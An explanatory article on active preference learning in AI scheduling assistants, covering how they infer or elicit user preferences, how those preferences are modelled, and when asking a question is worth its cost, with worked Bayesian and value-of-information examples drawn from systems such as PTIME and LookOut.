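# Active preference learning in scheduling assistants: when to ask the user and what to ask

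## What a scheduling assistant needs to know and how it can learn it

A scheduling assistant is a program that places, moves and declines meetings on someone's behalf. To do this well, it needs a description of what that person wants, which no one gives it in full. Preference learning is the part of machine learning that builds such descriptions from evidence, such as past choices, answers and complaints. The learning is active when the program chooses some of that evidence itself by deciding what to ask the user. A query is anything it presents to the user whose answer provides information about their preferences, such as a plain question, a comparison of two times or a list of slots. Researchers use the term elicitation for learning preferences by asking rather than watching. Every query takes some of the attention that the assistant was meant to save, so the central questions are when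 a query is worth sending and what it should contain.

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to set up a one-hour meeting with two colleagues. The three calendars share two free slots, Tuesday at 9:00 and Thursday at 16:00. Both slots meet every requirement she stated.

### What Nadia left out

Some of the missing information applies only to this meeting. The meeting may have to happen before a deadline on Wednesday, or one of the colleagues may be optional. These request details no longer matter once the meeting is over.

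Nadia may also have hard constraints, which no schedule may break. If she collects her son from school at 16:30 on Thursdays, the assistant can't use the Thursday slot, even if she generally likes afternoon meetings. Her lasting preferences are weaker but apply far more widely. A preference for morning meetings would favour Tuesday without requiring it, and would also affect hundreds of later requests.

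A scheduling assistant should distinguish the details of a request from the user's lasting preferences, because the answers differ in how long they stay useful. A request detail helps once, while a lasting preference can help every week. But the assistant can usually schedule the current meeting without knowing the lasting preference, so there is never an obvious moment to ask about it. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) describes PTIME, a scheduling assistant that made part of this distinction. It collected a user's general preferences at the start and the details of each meeting as it came up.

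Hard constraints and strong preferences are not always easy to tell apart. When Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrators and researchers at their own institute, they found that people had preferences about relaxing constraints, including "no Friday afternoon meetings because of childcare". The difference shows when a request is over-constrained, meaning that no schedule can meet all of it. In their example, Alice wants 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon, but no such time is available. Some people would cut the meeting to an hour. Alice would rather keep the 90 minutes and meet in the morning, but an assistant couldn't tell that from her request.

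### Five ways of finding out

The source that takes the least effort from Nadia is her own behaviour. If she has repeatedly picked mornings while afternoons were free, the assistant can infer that she likes mornings without asking her. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer when they could have chosen otherwise. Oh and Smith (2005) worked from this idea in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*. The inference is less reliable when people have little choice. Someone with a full calendar proposes whatever is left, and a junior employee takes the time that suits the boss.

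Oh and Smith's program corrected for both. Each slot the user proposed counted as a vote for that time of day, but the vote shrank as the calendar filled, so a proposal from a calendar that was 80% full counted for only 0.2. Refusing a free slot counted as a full vote against it. For meetings called by other people, the program also took the caller's rank into account. In a simulated organisation of four people, schedules built on the learned preferences were almost as good as those built on the true ones, with a difference of less than 0.04 in the average desirability of the booked slots. That is encouraging, but the simulated people deferred to rank exactly as the program assumed. Real calendars are also shaped by many things the program didn't model. For example, Nadia's run of Tuesday mornings might reflect a colleague's part-time week.

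Offering options takes slightly more effort from her. The assistant shows both slots and she clicks one, which books the meeting and gives the assistant a comparison to learn from. But she had delegated the choice, so this hands a little of the work back. Her click also doesn't show why she chose that slot. She might pick Tuesday because she likes mornings, wants the meeting early in the week or has the school run on Thursday, and each reason predicts different choices next month. The assistant learns nothing about times it didn't offer.

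An assistant can sometimes learn the reason by asking directly. "Do you generally prefer mornings?" might replace months of observation. Berry and colleagues list several problems with asking. People often know what they want but don't bother to enter it, and earlier studies found them reluctant unless the process was easy and the benefit clear, or unless they were required to. Sometimes they don't know what they want, or can't express it in the format provided. Asking can also change a preference or create one, as it might if Nadia had never thought about mornings before the assistant mentioned them.

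The assistant can also book Tuesday and wait to see whether Nadia moves the meeting. If she does, that is a correction, a change she makes, unasked, after the assistant has acted. Corrections are good evidence of what she prefers because they take effort. If she leaves the meeting in place, that is poor evidence that the time suits her, since she may not have noticed it or may have accepted an early start to avoid bothering two colleagues a second time. A correction also inconveniences those colleagues, who have already received an invitation. Even frequent feedback does not guarantee learning. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that most language models tested on a simulated year of calendar conflicts barely improved, although they received feedback after every decision.

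The remaining option is to search what is already on file. If Nadia has written "Thursdays are hopeless for me" in an email, asking her would waste her time. But searching requires access to private correspondence, and the records can disagree. A test case in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) concerns Selene, a dialysis patient. In her own notes, she favours Tuesday and Thursday mornings for her sessions. A coordinator reports that for six months she has attended on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons, and her sister sees her come home exhausted on those evenings. Yet Selene books client meetings on Mondays and Wednesdays as if those days were free. An assistant that merged all this into one calendar would be wrong however it resolved the conflict, or would block out most of her week. To pass, the assistant must notice the conflict, hold off, and ask Selene or the clinic.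 More searching would not have helped, partly because her notes describe what she would like and the coordinator's report describes what happens.

### Belief, utility and a single answer

None of these sources gives certainty, so the assistant assigns probabilities to the different things Nadia might want. Together, these probabilities are its belief. Oh and Smith suggest starting from whatever rough knowledge is available, such as whether the user is typically a morning or an afternoon person, and revising from there. Suppose time of day is the only difference between the slots that matters, and the starting belief is 70% that Nadia prefers mornings and 30% that she prefers afternoons.

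To choose a slot, the assistant needs both its belief about what the user prefers and a utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is for her. If the slot she prefers has a utility of 10 and the other has 0, booking Tuesday has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and booking Thursday has 0.3 × 10 = 3. With no further information, the assistant should book Tuesday.

Now the assistant asks whether she prefers mornings or afternoons. People misread questions, or answer with last week in mind, so suppose her answer is right nine times in ten, whichever she prefers. She answers "mornings". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

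P(prefers mornings, given the answer "mornings") = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

Of a hundred users like Nadia, 70 would prefer mornings, and 63 of those would say so. The other 30 would prefer afternoons, but 3 of them would say "mornings" by mistake. So 66 would say "mornings", and 63 of them would actually prefer mornings. Had Nadia said "afternoons", she would have been one of 34 users, only 7 of whom (about 21%) prefer mornings. Thursday would then have been the better booking, with an expected utility of about 7.9.

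Only the answer "afternoons" changes what the assistant does, and the assistant had a 34% chance of getting that answer. The value of information is the expected gain in utility from deciding after an answer instead of now, before subtracting the utility lost by asking. It depends entirely on answers that change what the assistant does.

The same rule applies to other kinds of evidence, and the update depends on how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. Suppose Nadia would leave a Tuesday booking alone 95% of the time if she preferred mornings, and 80% of the time if she preferred afternoons. Her silence then raises the belief that she prefers mornings from 70% to only about 73%, so an assistant that waits for corrections learns slowly. Repeating a question can also add less information than expected. A second "mornings" would raise the belief above 99% if errors in the two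 answers were independent, but someone who misread a question once will probably misread it again if the wording is the same.

### From the Calendar Apprentice to language models

Early systems learned mostly by observation. Tom Mitchell and colleagues described the best known of them, the Calendar Apprentice, in 1994. A secretary at their workplace had used it since 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings. The program learned decision trees (branching series of if-then tests) from the calendar entries. According to Oh and Smith, it used these trees to suggest values for the attributes of a new meeting, which the secretary could accept or overrule. The program therefore learned how the secretary managed the faculty member's time, which is not the same as learning the faculty member's own preferences.

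PTIME, built by SRI International, a research institute in California, added elicitation. It was part of CALO, a project to make an office assistant that learns, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded from 2003 to 2009. *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, an early paper by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, describes three planned sources of preferences: passive learning from the user's decisions, active learning, and direct advice such as "don't schedule meetings just before lunch". Berry and colleagues expected users to hand over more decisions as the program proved reliable, while the program learned when to involve them.

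PTIME's control component had decision points at which the system could settle a matter itself, ask the user, postpone it or do something else. A constraint reasoner worked out candidate schedules, each with one possible placement of the meeting and any changes to other events. A separate learner fitted the preferences used to rank the candidates.

An invented dialogue in the same paper shows what this was meant to be like for the user. Helen asks for a group meeting early next week, which conflicts with her other commitments. PTIME offers four options: meet on Monday without Bob, overlap a seminar on Tuesday, meet on Monday and put a report deadline at risk, or move her meeting with the boss. Helen replies that she does not mind some overlap and would like to see more options like that. Her reply narrows the search for this meeting. It may also reflect a lasting preference, and the program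 has to decide how far to generalise from it.

By 2007, PTIME's design had settled into a loop. The user stated general preferences in a few optional panels, then typed each request in restricted English. PTIME showed her candidate schedules, typically ten (Yorke-Smith, 2018, *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*), including both those it ranked highest and some chosen for variety. It used her choice and the options she passed over to adjust its preference model, the formula by which it ranked possible schedules for her. The system was designed to rely less on the weights she had initially stated as it learned more from her choices.

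Berry and colleagues dropped questions asked purely for learning from PTIME's everyday use, judging in 2007 that such interruptions would be too disruptive. The program instead learned only from choices users were already making. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011), the main account of the system, still uses the word "unobtrusively" to summarize how it learns. Avoiding extra questions rested on a reasonable assumption about users' patience, but it left PTIME unable to learn anything that a user neither stated at the start nor revealed through a choice.

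Large language models can follow instructions in ordinary prose, so assistants built on them no longer need panels or restricted English. They do not automatically learn better, though. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant connected to Google Calendar. Its supervising model is instructed to ask follow-up questions, one at a time, until it has all the required information, which for a new event is a title, a date and a time. The instructions include nothing about lasting preferences. Given Nadia's request, an assistant following them would probably ask her what day and time she wanted, which is the decision she was trying to hand over.

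### What current assistants do when a preference is missing

Left to themselves, assistants mostly go ahead without the information they need. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as personal assistants to 20 simulated users, which are programs that answer in place of people. Each user had standing rules that they never volunteered. One user, for example, avoided crowded or loud events. There were 284 rules in all, 40 of them about scheduling. The assistant first handled a series of everyday tasks, during which it could ask the user anything. Then the user went offline, and the assistant received a new task whose right answer depended on one of the rules.

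With no special instructions, the models scored at least 62 percentage points lower than they did when the researchers gave them the relevant rule. Prompts encouraging them to ask about standing preferences recovered at most 15.5% of that gap. So the models could apply a preference once they had it, but they rarely obtained it.

The 62 points overstate the loss an ordinary user would see, because Wu and colleagues kept only rules that go against what a sensible assistant would do by default, and only test tasks that an assistant failed without the rule. Sensible defaults would satisfy many real preferences. This selection less easily explains the small effect of prompting. Telling an assistant to ask doesn't help much when nothing in the current task indicates which of a person's many preferences will matter later.

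Missing request details should be easier to spot, because the assistant can check them against a list. Sun (2026) tested this in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, using requests that lacked up to four required fields: date, start time, duration and attendees. When a small model, IBM's Granite 4 micro, had to decide in a single prompt whether to book or ask, it succeeded in 75% of runs with two fields missing and 10% with all four missing. It often booked too early, especially when a request mentioned a detail without supplying it, as in "Jack's usual slot". Adding a separate step that first checked whether every field was usable raised the success rate to 100% in all conditions.

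With another small model, Llama 3 8B, the check correctly found that only the duration was missing, but the program then asked what time the meeting should start. Restricting the question to the missing field fixed this. These models are far weaker than the ones Wu and colleagues tested, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current assistants would do. The remedy also works only where someone can write the list of fields in advance, and nobody has such a list for Nadia's lasting preferences.

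### A small case of the alignment problem

If the assistant books Thursday at 16:00, it has done what Nadia asked but may have left her son waiting at the school gate. Wu and colleagues argue that an assistant that doesn't know a user's standing preferences can follow an instruction exactly and still do something the user would reject. They therefore define success as the expected utility of future tasks under the user's true preferences, minus a penalty for asking questions. The assistant never observes those preferences directly, so it has to rely on an estimate of them.

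AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, has this structure at every scale. A system acts for someone whose aims it only partly knows, and its success depends on how well it serves those aims, not its estimate of them. Better planning does not correct a wrong estimate, so a more skilled scheduler that is wrong about Nadia's preferences will still choose the wrong slot, even if it does so faster.

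Scheduling preferences are unusually easy to study in a user's calendar because there is one person to satisfy, the options are few, the result is known within days, and the user can normally undo it. Being able to undo a booking matters most for what carries over to other settings, because booking first and waiting for a correction makes sense only while mistakes are easy to reverse.

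## Describing a user's scheduling preferences so that answers can be used

An assistant can use an answer only if its preference model can represent it. Suppose Nadia says she doesn't mind an early start if it means both colleagues can come. A model with one number for how much she likes mornings and another for how much she cares about attendance can't represent this, because how much she minds an early start depends on who can come. The assistant could adjust one of the numbers or ignore the remark, but its model of her preferences would be wrong either way.

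The model also determines how many answers the assistant needs. Every preference model has blanks for each user, such as weights, ratings or statements. A user might fill in seven blanks in a few minutes, but almost nobody would fill in 400. Richer models can describe more people accurately, but they usually have more blanks, and the assistant has to guess any that are left empty. Berry and colleagues faced this trade-off when they designed PTIME's model, which also had to be one that users could understand and a program could search quickly.

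### What people consider when they schedule

SRI interviewed people about how they liked to arrange their meetings and free time, and what they did when two commitments clashed. For a week, the participants also recorded their schedules, the requests they made and received, and how they negotiated times.

Berry and colleagues sorted the factors people named into seven groups: the importance of the meeting, its urgency, how interesting it was, relationships with the host and other participants, the effect on other meetings, how often the meeting had already moved, and the preferences of everyone involved. People named much the same factors but differed considerably in which mattered most to them. A designer can therefore use one set of criteria for every user, and the assistant only has to learn how much each criterion matters to that user.

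The designers drew on these interviews and earlier research to choose seven criteria for the model:

- the time window for the requested meeting
- its duration
- overlaps, conflicts and ordering between the new meeting and existing ones
- location
- participants
- changes to the time or duration of existing meetings
- the preferences of the other people affected

PTIME has no separate criteria for importance, urgency or interest. Its designers also left out how much a candidate schedule disturbs the calendar as a whole and how well it would survive a meeting that runs late. They did so for computational reasons: PTIME's search program calculated a schedule's score from how well it met individual constraints, and these two properties depend on the whole schedule. So asking Nadia whether she likes some slack between meetings would have been pointless, even if she felt strongly about it.

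In *On Scheduling Events and Tasks by an Intelligent Calendar Assistant* (2009), Refanidis and Yorke-Smith proposed a much longer list of criteria that included slack, travel, free time and how evenly work is spread over the week. In one of their examples, a schedule could split 12 hours of free time into three blocks of four hours or into blocks of five, five and two. They concluded that the better split depends on the user. Each criterion adds a value that the assistant has to fill in and can usefully ask about.

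### One weight per criterion

The simplest model is a weighted sum. The assistant scores each candidate schedule from 0 to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much the user cares about that criterion, and adds the results.

An earlier version of PTIME worked this way, using features such as start and end times. Berry and colleagues found that this approach made searching for good schedules straightforward and that the program learned the weights effectively. Researchers still describe users with weights. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), a language model recommends flights to a user with fixed weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each round, the model is shown which flight the user prefers and revises its belief about the weights.

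A weighted sum can't represent preferences in which the importance of one criterion depends on another. Suppose Nadia is scheduling a meeting with two colleagues and has to choose between a full hour in the late afternoon and half an hour in the morning, when she prefers to meet. If both colleagues can come, she wants the full hour because they have a lot to settle. If only one can come, she prefers the short morning meeting. A weighted sum adds the same amount for attendance to both options, so attendance can't change which one scores higher, and the assistant will get one of the two cases wrong whatever the weights.

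Asking more questions would not solve this. Nadia's choice in the first case would raise the weight on duration and her choice in the second would lower it, so she would look inconsistent even though her preferences are sensible.

### Adding terms for pairs of criteria

PTIME's designers replaced the weighted sum with a second-order Choquet integral, a formula that adds a term for every pair of criteria:

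F = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the schedule's score on criterion i. The first sum runs over the criteria and the second over every pair. The coefficient aᵢ, between 0 and 1, describes how important criterion i is. The coefficient aᵢⱼ, between −1 and 1, describes how criteria i and j interact, and it multiplies the lower of their two scores.

A positive interaction term means the two criteria are complementary, so doing well on one is worth more if the schedule also does well on the other. A positive term for duration and attendance solves the problem above, because the full hour then earns a bonus only when both colleagues come. A negative term means the criteria are substitutes, so once a schedule does well on one, doing well on the other adds less. If every interaction term is zero, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

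In Nadia's original request, suppose Tuesday at 9:00 suits her very well (0.9) but her colleagues badly (0.2), while Thursday at 16:00 is tolerable for everyone (0.5 and 0.5). The slots are equal on everything else, so only three coefficients matter: one for her own time preference, one for her colleagues' preferences and one for the two together.

| Own time | Colleagues | Pair | Tuesday 9:00 | Thursday 16:00 |
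|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the second row, Tuesday scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41. The positive pair term favours the slot that is acceptable to everyone. With the negative term in the third row, a slot only needs to suit one side very well, so Tuesday wins by a wide margin.

This flexibility makes Nadia's answers harder to interpret. Suppose she picks Thursday. Her choice fits the second row, but it also fits a weighted sum with 0.3 on her own time and 0.7 on her colleagues' preferences, which gives the same two scores. She may be putting her colleagues first, or she may want a time that nobody hates. To find out, the assistant could offer a third slot that suits her colleagues very well (0.9) but her badly (0.2). If she is putting her colleagues first, the third slot scores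 0.69 and beats Thursday. If she wants a time that nobody hates, it scores only 0.41. An assistant limited to weighted sums would have concluded from her first choice that she would accept the third slot, and would have had no reason to ask.

With seven criteria, the model has 28 parameters, 7 for the importance of each criterion and 21 for the pairs. A Choquet integral with terms for groups of every size would have 128. Berry and colleagues stopped at pairs because these had usually seemed to be enough in practical applications elsewhere. The model therefore can't represent a preference that depends on three criteria at once, such as accepting an overlap only when the meeting is short and online.

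The number of values to fill in grows quickly as designers add criteria. Refanidis and Yorke-Smith recommended weighted sums for combining scores across separate events, where they thought the values could be treated as independent, and Choquet integrals for combining different criteria for the same event or schedule. Their full proposal contains five such integrals. Even if each covered interactions only between pairs of criteria, the assistant would need 78 coefficients for every user, in addition to the weights in the sums. Most of those would have to be defaults or be learned by observing the user. If a user skipped all the setup questions, PTIME defaulted to equal importance for every criterion and no interactions, which is an average.

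### A table of ratings

A table of ratings can describe a user's preferences without any criteria. The table in *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost* (Le, Tabakhi and colleagues, 2018) has a row for each task, a column for each time step, and a rating from 1 to 10 in each cell. The tasks could be meetings, though the paper's example uses household devices. The answer to a question such as "How likely are you to use the kitchen outlet from 12-2pm?" fills one cell, and the answer to a question about a four-hour period fills two.

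A table can describe irregular patterns that a general preference for mornings would miss. Nadia might like 9:00 and 14:00 but hate the hour before lunch, and she might prefer different times for interviews than for team meetings. Oh and Smith instead learned one time-of-day curve for each user, which is like a single row shared by all of that person's meetings.

The disadvantage is that the table can be large, since ten kinds of meeting and 40 working hours a week make 400 cells. Le and colleagues relied on similar tasks having similar rows. In their example, the ratings for two lights never differ by more than one point in any of the 12 columns, so the ratings for one light are a good estimate of the ratings for the other. When rows are this closely related, a program can estimate most of the table from a few entries.

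Le and colleagues expected the same of meetings, reasoning that someone's preferences for meeting one colleague are probably very similar to those for meeting another. That seems reasonable for Nadia's routine catch-ups but is riskier for an unusual meeting, where the assistant has the least direct evidence and copying from similar rows is most likely to mislead. They also assumed that users answer consistently, so that two questions about the same cell always produce the same rating. Real users will sometimes rate the same slot 6 one week and 8 the next.

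A table also can't record a condition it has no row or column for. If Nadia's rating for Tuesday at 9:00 depends on whether both colleagues can come, the table needs separate rows for each case, and every further condition multiplies the number of rows again.

### Statements in plain language

Assistants built on language models can store preferences as sentences. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a scheduling agent whose plans follow written policies. In one example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, and the user replies that they would prefer the speaker to attend in person. The agent adds a policy that remote participation is not preferred and applies it from then on.

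A sentence can hold a condition that would otherwise need an interaction term or extra rows, such as "mornings, unless that means leaving someone out". A single answer may be enough to write it, and Nadia can read and correct it, which she couldn't easily do with a coefficient of −0.4. But the assistant may generalise too far. The user in the Zoom example may have cared only about that speaker, or only about that event, and the new policy contains neither limit.

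Sentences also often leave out how strong a preference is. From "prefers mornings", the assistant can't tell whether a morning slot is worth moving two other meetings for, so the language model has to rely on its own assumptions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a doctor's appointment clashed with a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. Qwen3-32B put the incident meeting first because medical visits can generally be rescheduled. GPT-5 put the doctor's appointment first, which was right for that user.

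To learn a user's preferences, an assistant needs more than a place to write them down. Li and colleagues gave a small language model a notebook that held up to ten short strategies about the user. The notebook alone reduced the model's error rate on calendar conflicts from 45% to 41%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions and use of the notebook then reduced it to 12%. However, the simulated users followed fixed rules about event attributes, which short written strategies are well suited to describe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions also depend on things like fatigue or not being in the mood for meetings that day.

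An assistant that stores one set of sentences as fact has no record of how sure it is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the sentences as hypotheses instead. Its system, REVOIR, weighs asking a question against acting at once. A language model proposes statements about what the user might want and rates from 0 to 10 how well the conversation fits each one, and the program turns the ratings into weights. After each answer, the model can drop unlikely statements and add new ones. The weighted statements serve the same purpose as the belief about Nadia's mornings, but the weights come from a language model's judgement, whereas Bayes' rule would use explicit probabilities for each answer.

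Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two ways of organising these hypotheses, using simulated users who wanted breakfast made to their taste. One version kept six complete profiles of the user, each a list of preferences. The other kept 16 separate statements, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability. Both versions asked roughly two questions per task. When the system had no example profiles to learn from, the breakfasts satisfied 33% to 36% of the user's preferences with complete profiles and 49% to 52% with separate statements. A model that knew the true preferences satisfied 65.5%.

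The separate statements probably did better because six profiles can cover only a tiny fraction of the 65,536 combinations that sixteen yes-or-no statements allow, and a profile that is right about butter may be wrong about coffee. The gap narrowed when the researchers supplied example profiles from other users. Complete profiles then scored 48% to 50%, and separate statements scored about 56%. So part of the original problem was that the language model lacked examples of realistic profiles.

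Giving each statement its own probability treats the statements as independent, as a weighted sum does with its criteria. If Nadia's liking for mornings and her dislike of Mondays both come from a long commute, learning about one should change the assistant's belief about the other, but this method has no direct way to do that. The method still seems the better starting point for scheduling, because a statement can include its own conditions. However, the evidence comes from breakfast choices, simulated users and an older model, Llama 3.1 70B.

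### Asking about the model or about examples

An assistant can fill in its model by asking about the model directly, as in "Does duration matter more to you than avoiding overlaps?", or by asking the user to choose between examples, as in "Tuesday at 9:00 or Thursday at 16:00?" Both can provide evidence about the same numbers. Suppose Nadia's preferences are a weighted sum of her own convenience and her colleagues', with weights that add up to 1. If she says her own convenience matters more, its weight must be above 0.5. If she picks Tuesday over Thursday, the weight on her own convenience must be above about 0.43, given the scores used earlier.

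PTIME asked users about the preference model itself. In one setup panel, users sorted the criteria into four levels of importance, and the program looked for coefficients that fitted their answers. It inferred the importance of each criterion from its level, and the interaction between each pair from their relative positions. Relative positions seem like weak evidence for interactions, since knowing that duration matters more than overlap doesn't show whether the two are complementary. When answers conflicted, the program relaxed or dropped some of them without consulting the user, because Berry and colleagues thought that asking would cause more confusion than it was worth.

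Berry and colleagues had three reasons for asking users about the preference model instead of showing them invented examples. People already understand scheduling, so they could judge general statements more easily than an invented example, especially an over-constrained one that required them to absorb several other people's calendars and preferences first. PTIME would also collect plenty of real examples later, when users chose among its suggestions for meetings they already had in mind. Finally, a short setup let people start using the program straight away. The researchers also noted that a direct answer about the model carries more information than a choice between examples, although their own tests did not show that the resulting models performed better than random ones. Emma, a later assistant described by Refanidis and Yorke-Smith, kept the approach and let users rate eight factors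 against each other.

The main argument for examples is that people may find them easier to understand than a model. General statements can also be ambiguous. "Duration matters more than overlap" might mean that Nadia would accept a 30-minute overlap to avoid losing five minutes of the meeting, or only that she would accept a five-minute overlap to avoid losing half of it. An example gives both amounts, so neither Nadia nor the assistant has to guess what the other means.

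An assistant that learns from examples also doesn't have to assume one formula for the user's preferences. Oh and Smith thought that complex preferences were hard to elicit directly. For decisions such as which existing meeting to move, their program compared the option the user chose with each alternative and learned to predict which of two options the user would prefer, without assuming that the preferences formed a weighted sum. However, a program that assumes less needs more comparisons before it can predict the result of a new one.

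The two kinds of question therefore suit different parameters. "Do you generally prefer mornings?" is easy to answer. Nobody could usefully answer "How complementary are duration and attendance?", but Nadia could easily say whether she would prefer a full hour on Thursday or half an hour on Tuesday if both colleagues could attend, and then answer again if only one could. SRI's objection to invented examples is weakest when the example is a real request, because she already knows who needs to be there and why. Berry and colleagues were considering a similar division for the model, with a simple weighted sum for requests that leave plenty of choice and the 28-coefficient version for requests that require a compromise.

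## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Even with a good model of Nadia, an assistant must decide on each request whether to ask her a question or make the booking. The simplest approach is a fixed rule. In ScheduleMe, the language-model assistant that Wijerathne and colleagues built, the component that creates events must check each new one for conflicts. If it finds one, it must explain the conflict and ask the user; otherwise, it books the event.

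A rule like this is easy to write, and users can predict what it will do. But a calendar conflict is weak evidence that a question would help. If the new meeting overlaps a reminder to water the plants, the assistant would ask Nadia a pointless question. Her actual request causes no conflict because both slots are free, so the assistant would book Thursday at 16:00 without asking, and she would miss picking up her son from school.

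### Two confidence thresholds

An older approach bases the decision on the assistant's confidence in its prediction. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described a calendar assistant that recorded how its user responded to each meeting invitation, along with the situation at the time. When a new invitation arrived, the assistant looked up the most similar stored situations, perhaps five, and predicted the response that fitted them best.

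The assistant also calculated a confidence score for the prediction. The score was high if the closest matching case was much closer than any case in which the user had done something else, and if most of the close cases agreed. It was low if the assistant had seen few similar situations. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggested the action and waited for the user to accept it or do something else. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and recorded what it had done in a report the user could inspect. Below the "tell-me" threshold, it neither made a suggestion nor acted.

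Users set the two thresholds themselves, separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. Nadia might let the assistant decline webinar invitations from newsletters at a confidence of 0.6 but require 0.95 before it cancelled a client meeting.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven of these assistants with simulated users on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven came to predict mostly correctly, with high confidence in most of the correct predictions and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Thresholds depend on this pattern, but they expected real users to be less consistent and the assistants to take longer to learn from them. They also thought people would find it easier to trust an assistant that took over more tasks only as it gained experience and could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar past cases.

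The method's weakness is that its confidence score summarises how closely a new invitation resembles old ones, rather than the probability that the prediction is right. Predictions with a score of 0.8 may be right more or less than 80% of the time, so the user has to choose a threshold by looking at past predictions and finding a score that separates the good ones from the bad. The method also provides no principle for setting the threshold, and no way to adjust it when the user is busy or a mistake would be unusually serious.

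### Deriving the thresholds from utilities

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule something or look at her calendar. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or drafted an appointment for her to check.

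Horvitz chose between these options by giving each one a utility for the case in which the user wants the service and another for the case in which she doesn't. His scale ran from 0 to 1, but larger numbers make the method easier to follow:

| | She wants the meeting | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking about a wanted meeting is worth slightly less than booking it at once, because she has to answer first. Asking about an unwanted one wastes a moment of her time, which is much better than an unwanted booking. If p is the probability that she wants the meeting, the expected utilities are:

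Act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Ask: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 2 > 0, which means p > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 20p − 10 > 10p − 2, which means p > 0.8. The assistant should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8. Asking has its largest advantage at p = 0.5, where it is worth 3 and the other two options are worth 0.

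Maes and Kozierok's users set the same kind of thresholds by hand, but these change with the circumstances. If an unwanted booking would send invitations to a client and has a utility of −30 instead of −10, the threshold for acting rises from 0.8 to about 0.93. If Nadia is preparing for a board meeting and any question lowers the utility of asking by another 3 points, that utility becomes 5 or −5, and asking is no longer the best option at any probability. The assistant should then act above 0.5 and do nothing below it.

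In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, and less when the screen is large enough to show the appointment without covering what she is reading. Failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, so the program should then act at a lower probability that she wants help.

LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't find a day and time in the message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to finish. Horvitz recommended this because a small correct step still saves effort and leaves nothing to undo. Nadia's assistant could similarly pencil both slots into her own calendar before sending any invitations.

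### What an answer is worth

LookOut's calculation suits an assistant that doesn't know whether the user wants a meeting. Nadia has already asked for one, but her assistant doesn't know which slot she would prefer. The value of asking her a question depends on what the assistant would do after each possible answer.

Statisticians and decision theorists worked out how to calculate this in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted the calculation for assistants built on language models. If b is the assistant's current belief, let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action it could take under that belief. The value of information of a question q is then:

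VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers. P(y) is the probability of answer y, and b_y is the belief the assistant would hold after hearing it. The assistant should ask only if VoI(q) is greater than the burden of asking. If several questions pass this test, it should choose the one whose VoI(q) exceeds its burden by the most.

Suppose again that the assistant is 70% sure Nadia prefers mornings. A slot she likes is worth 10. A slot she dislikes still lets the meeting happen, so this time it is worth 4 instead of 0. If the assistant acts now, it should book Tuesday, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it asks first and gets a true answer, it will book a slot she likes, for a utility of 10. The value of information is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8, so asking is worthwhile only if the question itself reduces her utility by less than 1.8.

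The question is worth less if her answers are less reliable. If they are right nine times in ten and the assistant follows them, it books the slot she likes 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 9.4. The question is then worth 1.2. If the assistant is already more than 90% sure that she prefers mornings, the question is worth nothing, because mornings would still be more likely even if she answered "afternoons".

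The value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be, which confidence doesn't measure. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure which slot is right, and Nadia would answer correctly if asked. If the wrong slot would be 6 points worse for her, asking is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points. If the wrong slot would make her miss the school run and be 60 points worse, asking is worth 3 points. A single confidence threshold would treat both cases alike. So would a separate threshold for each kind of action, because both cases involve booking a one-hour meeting.

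The value of information, before subtracting the burden of asking, is never negative if the assistant's probabilities are sound, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include a proof of this. Only answers that change a decision add value, so the assistant shouldn't ask a question if nobody can name an answer that would change the booking, now or later.

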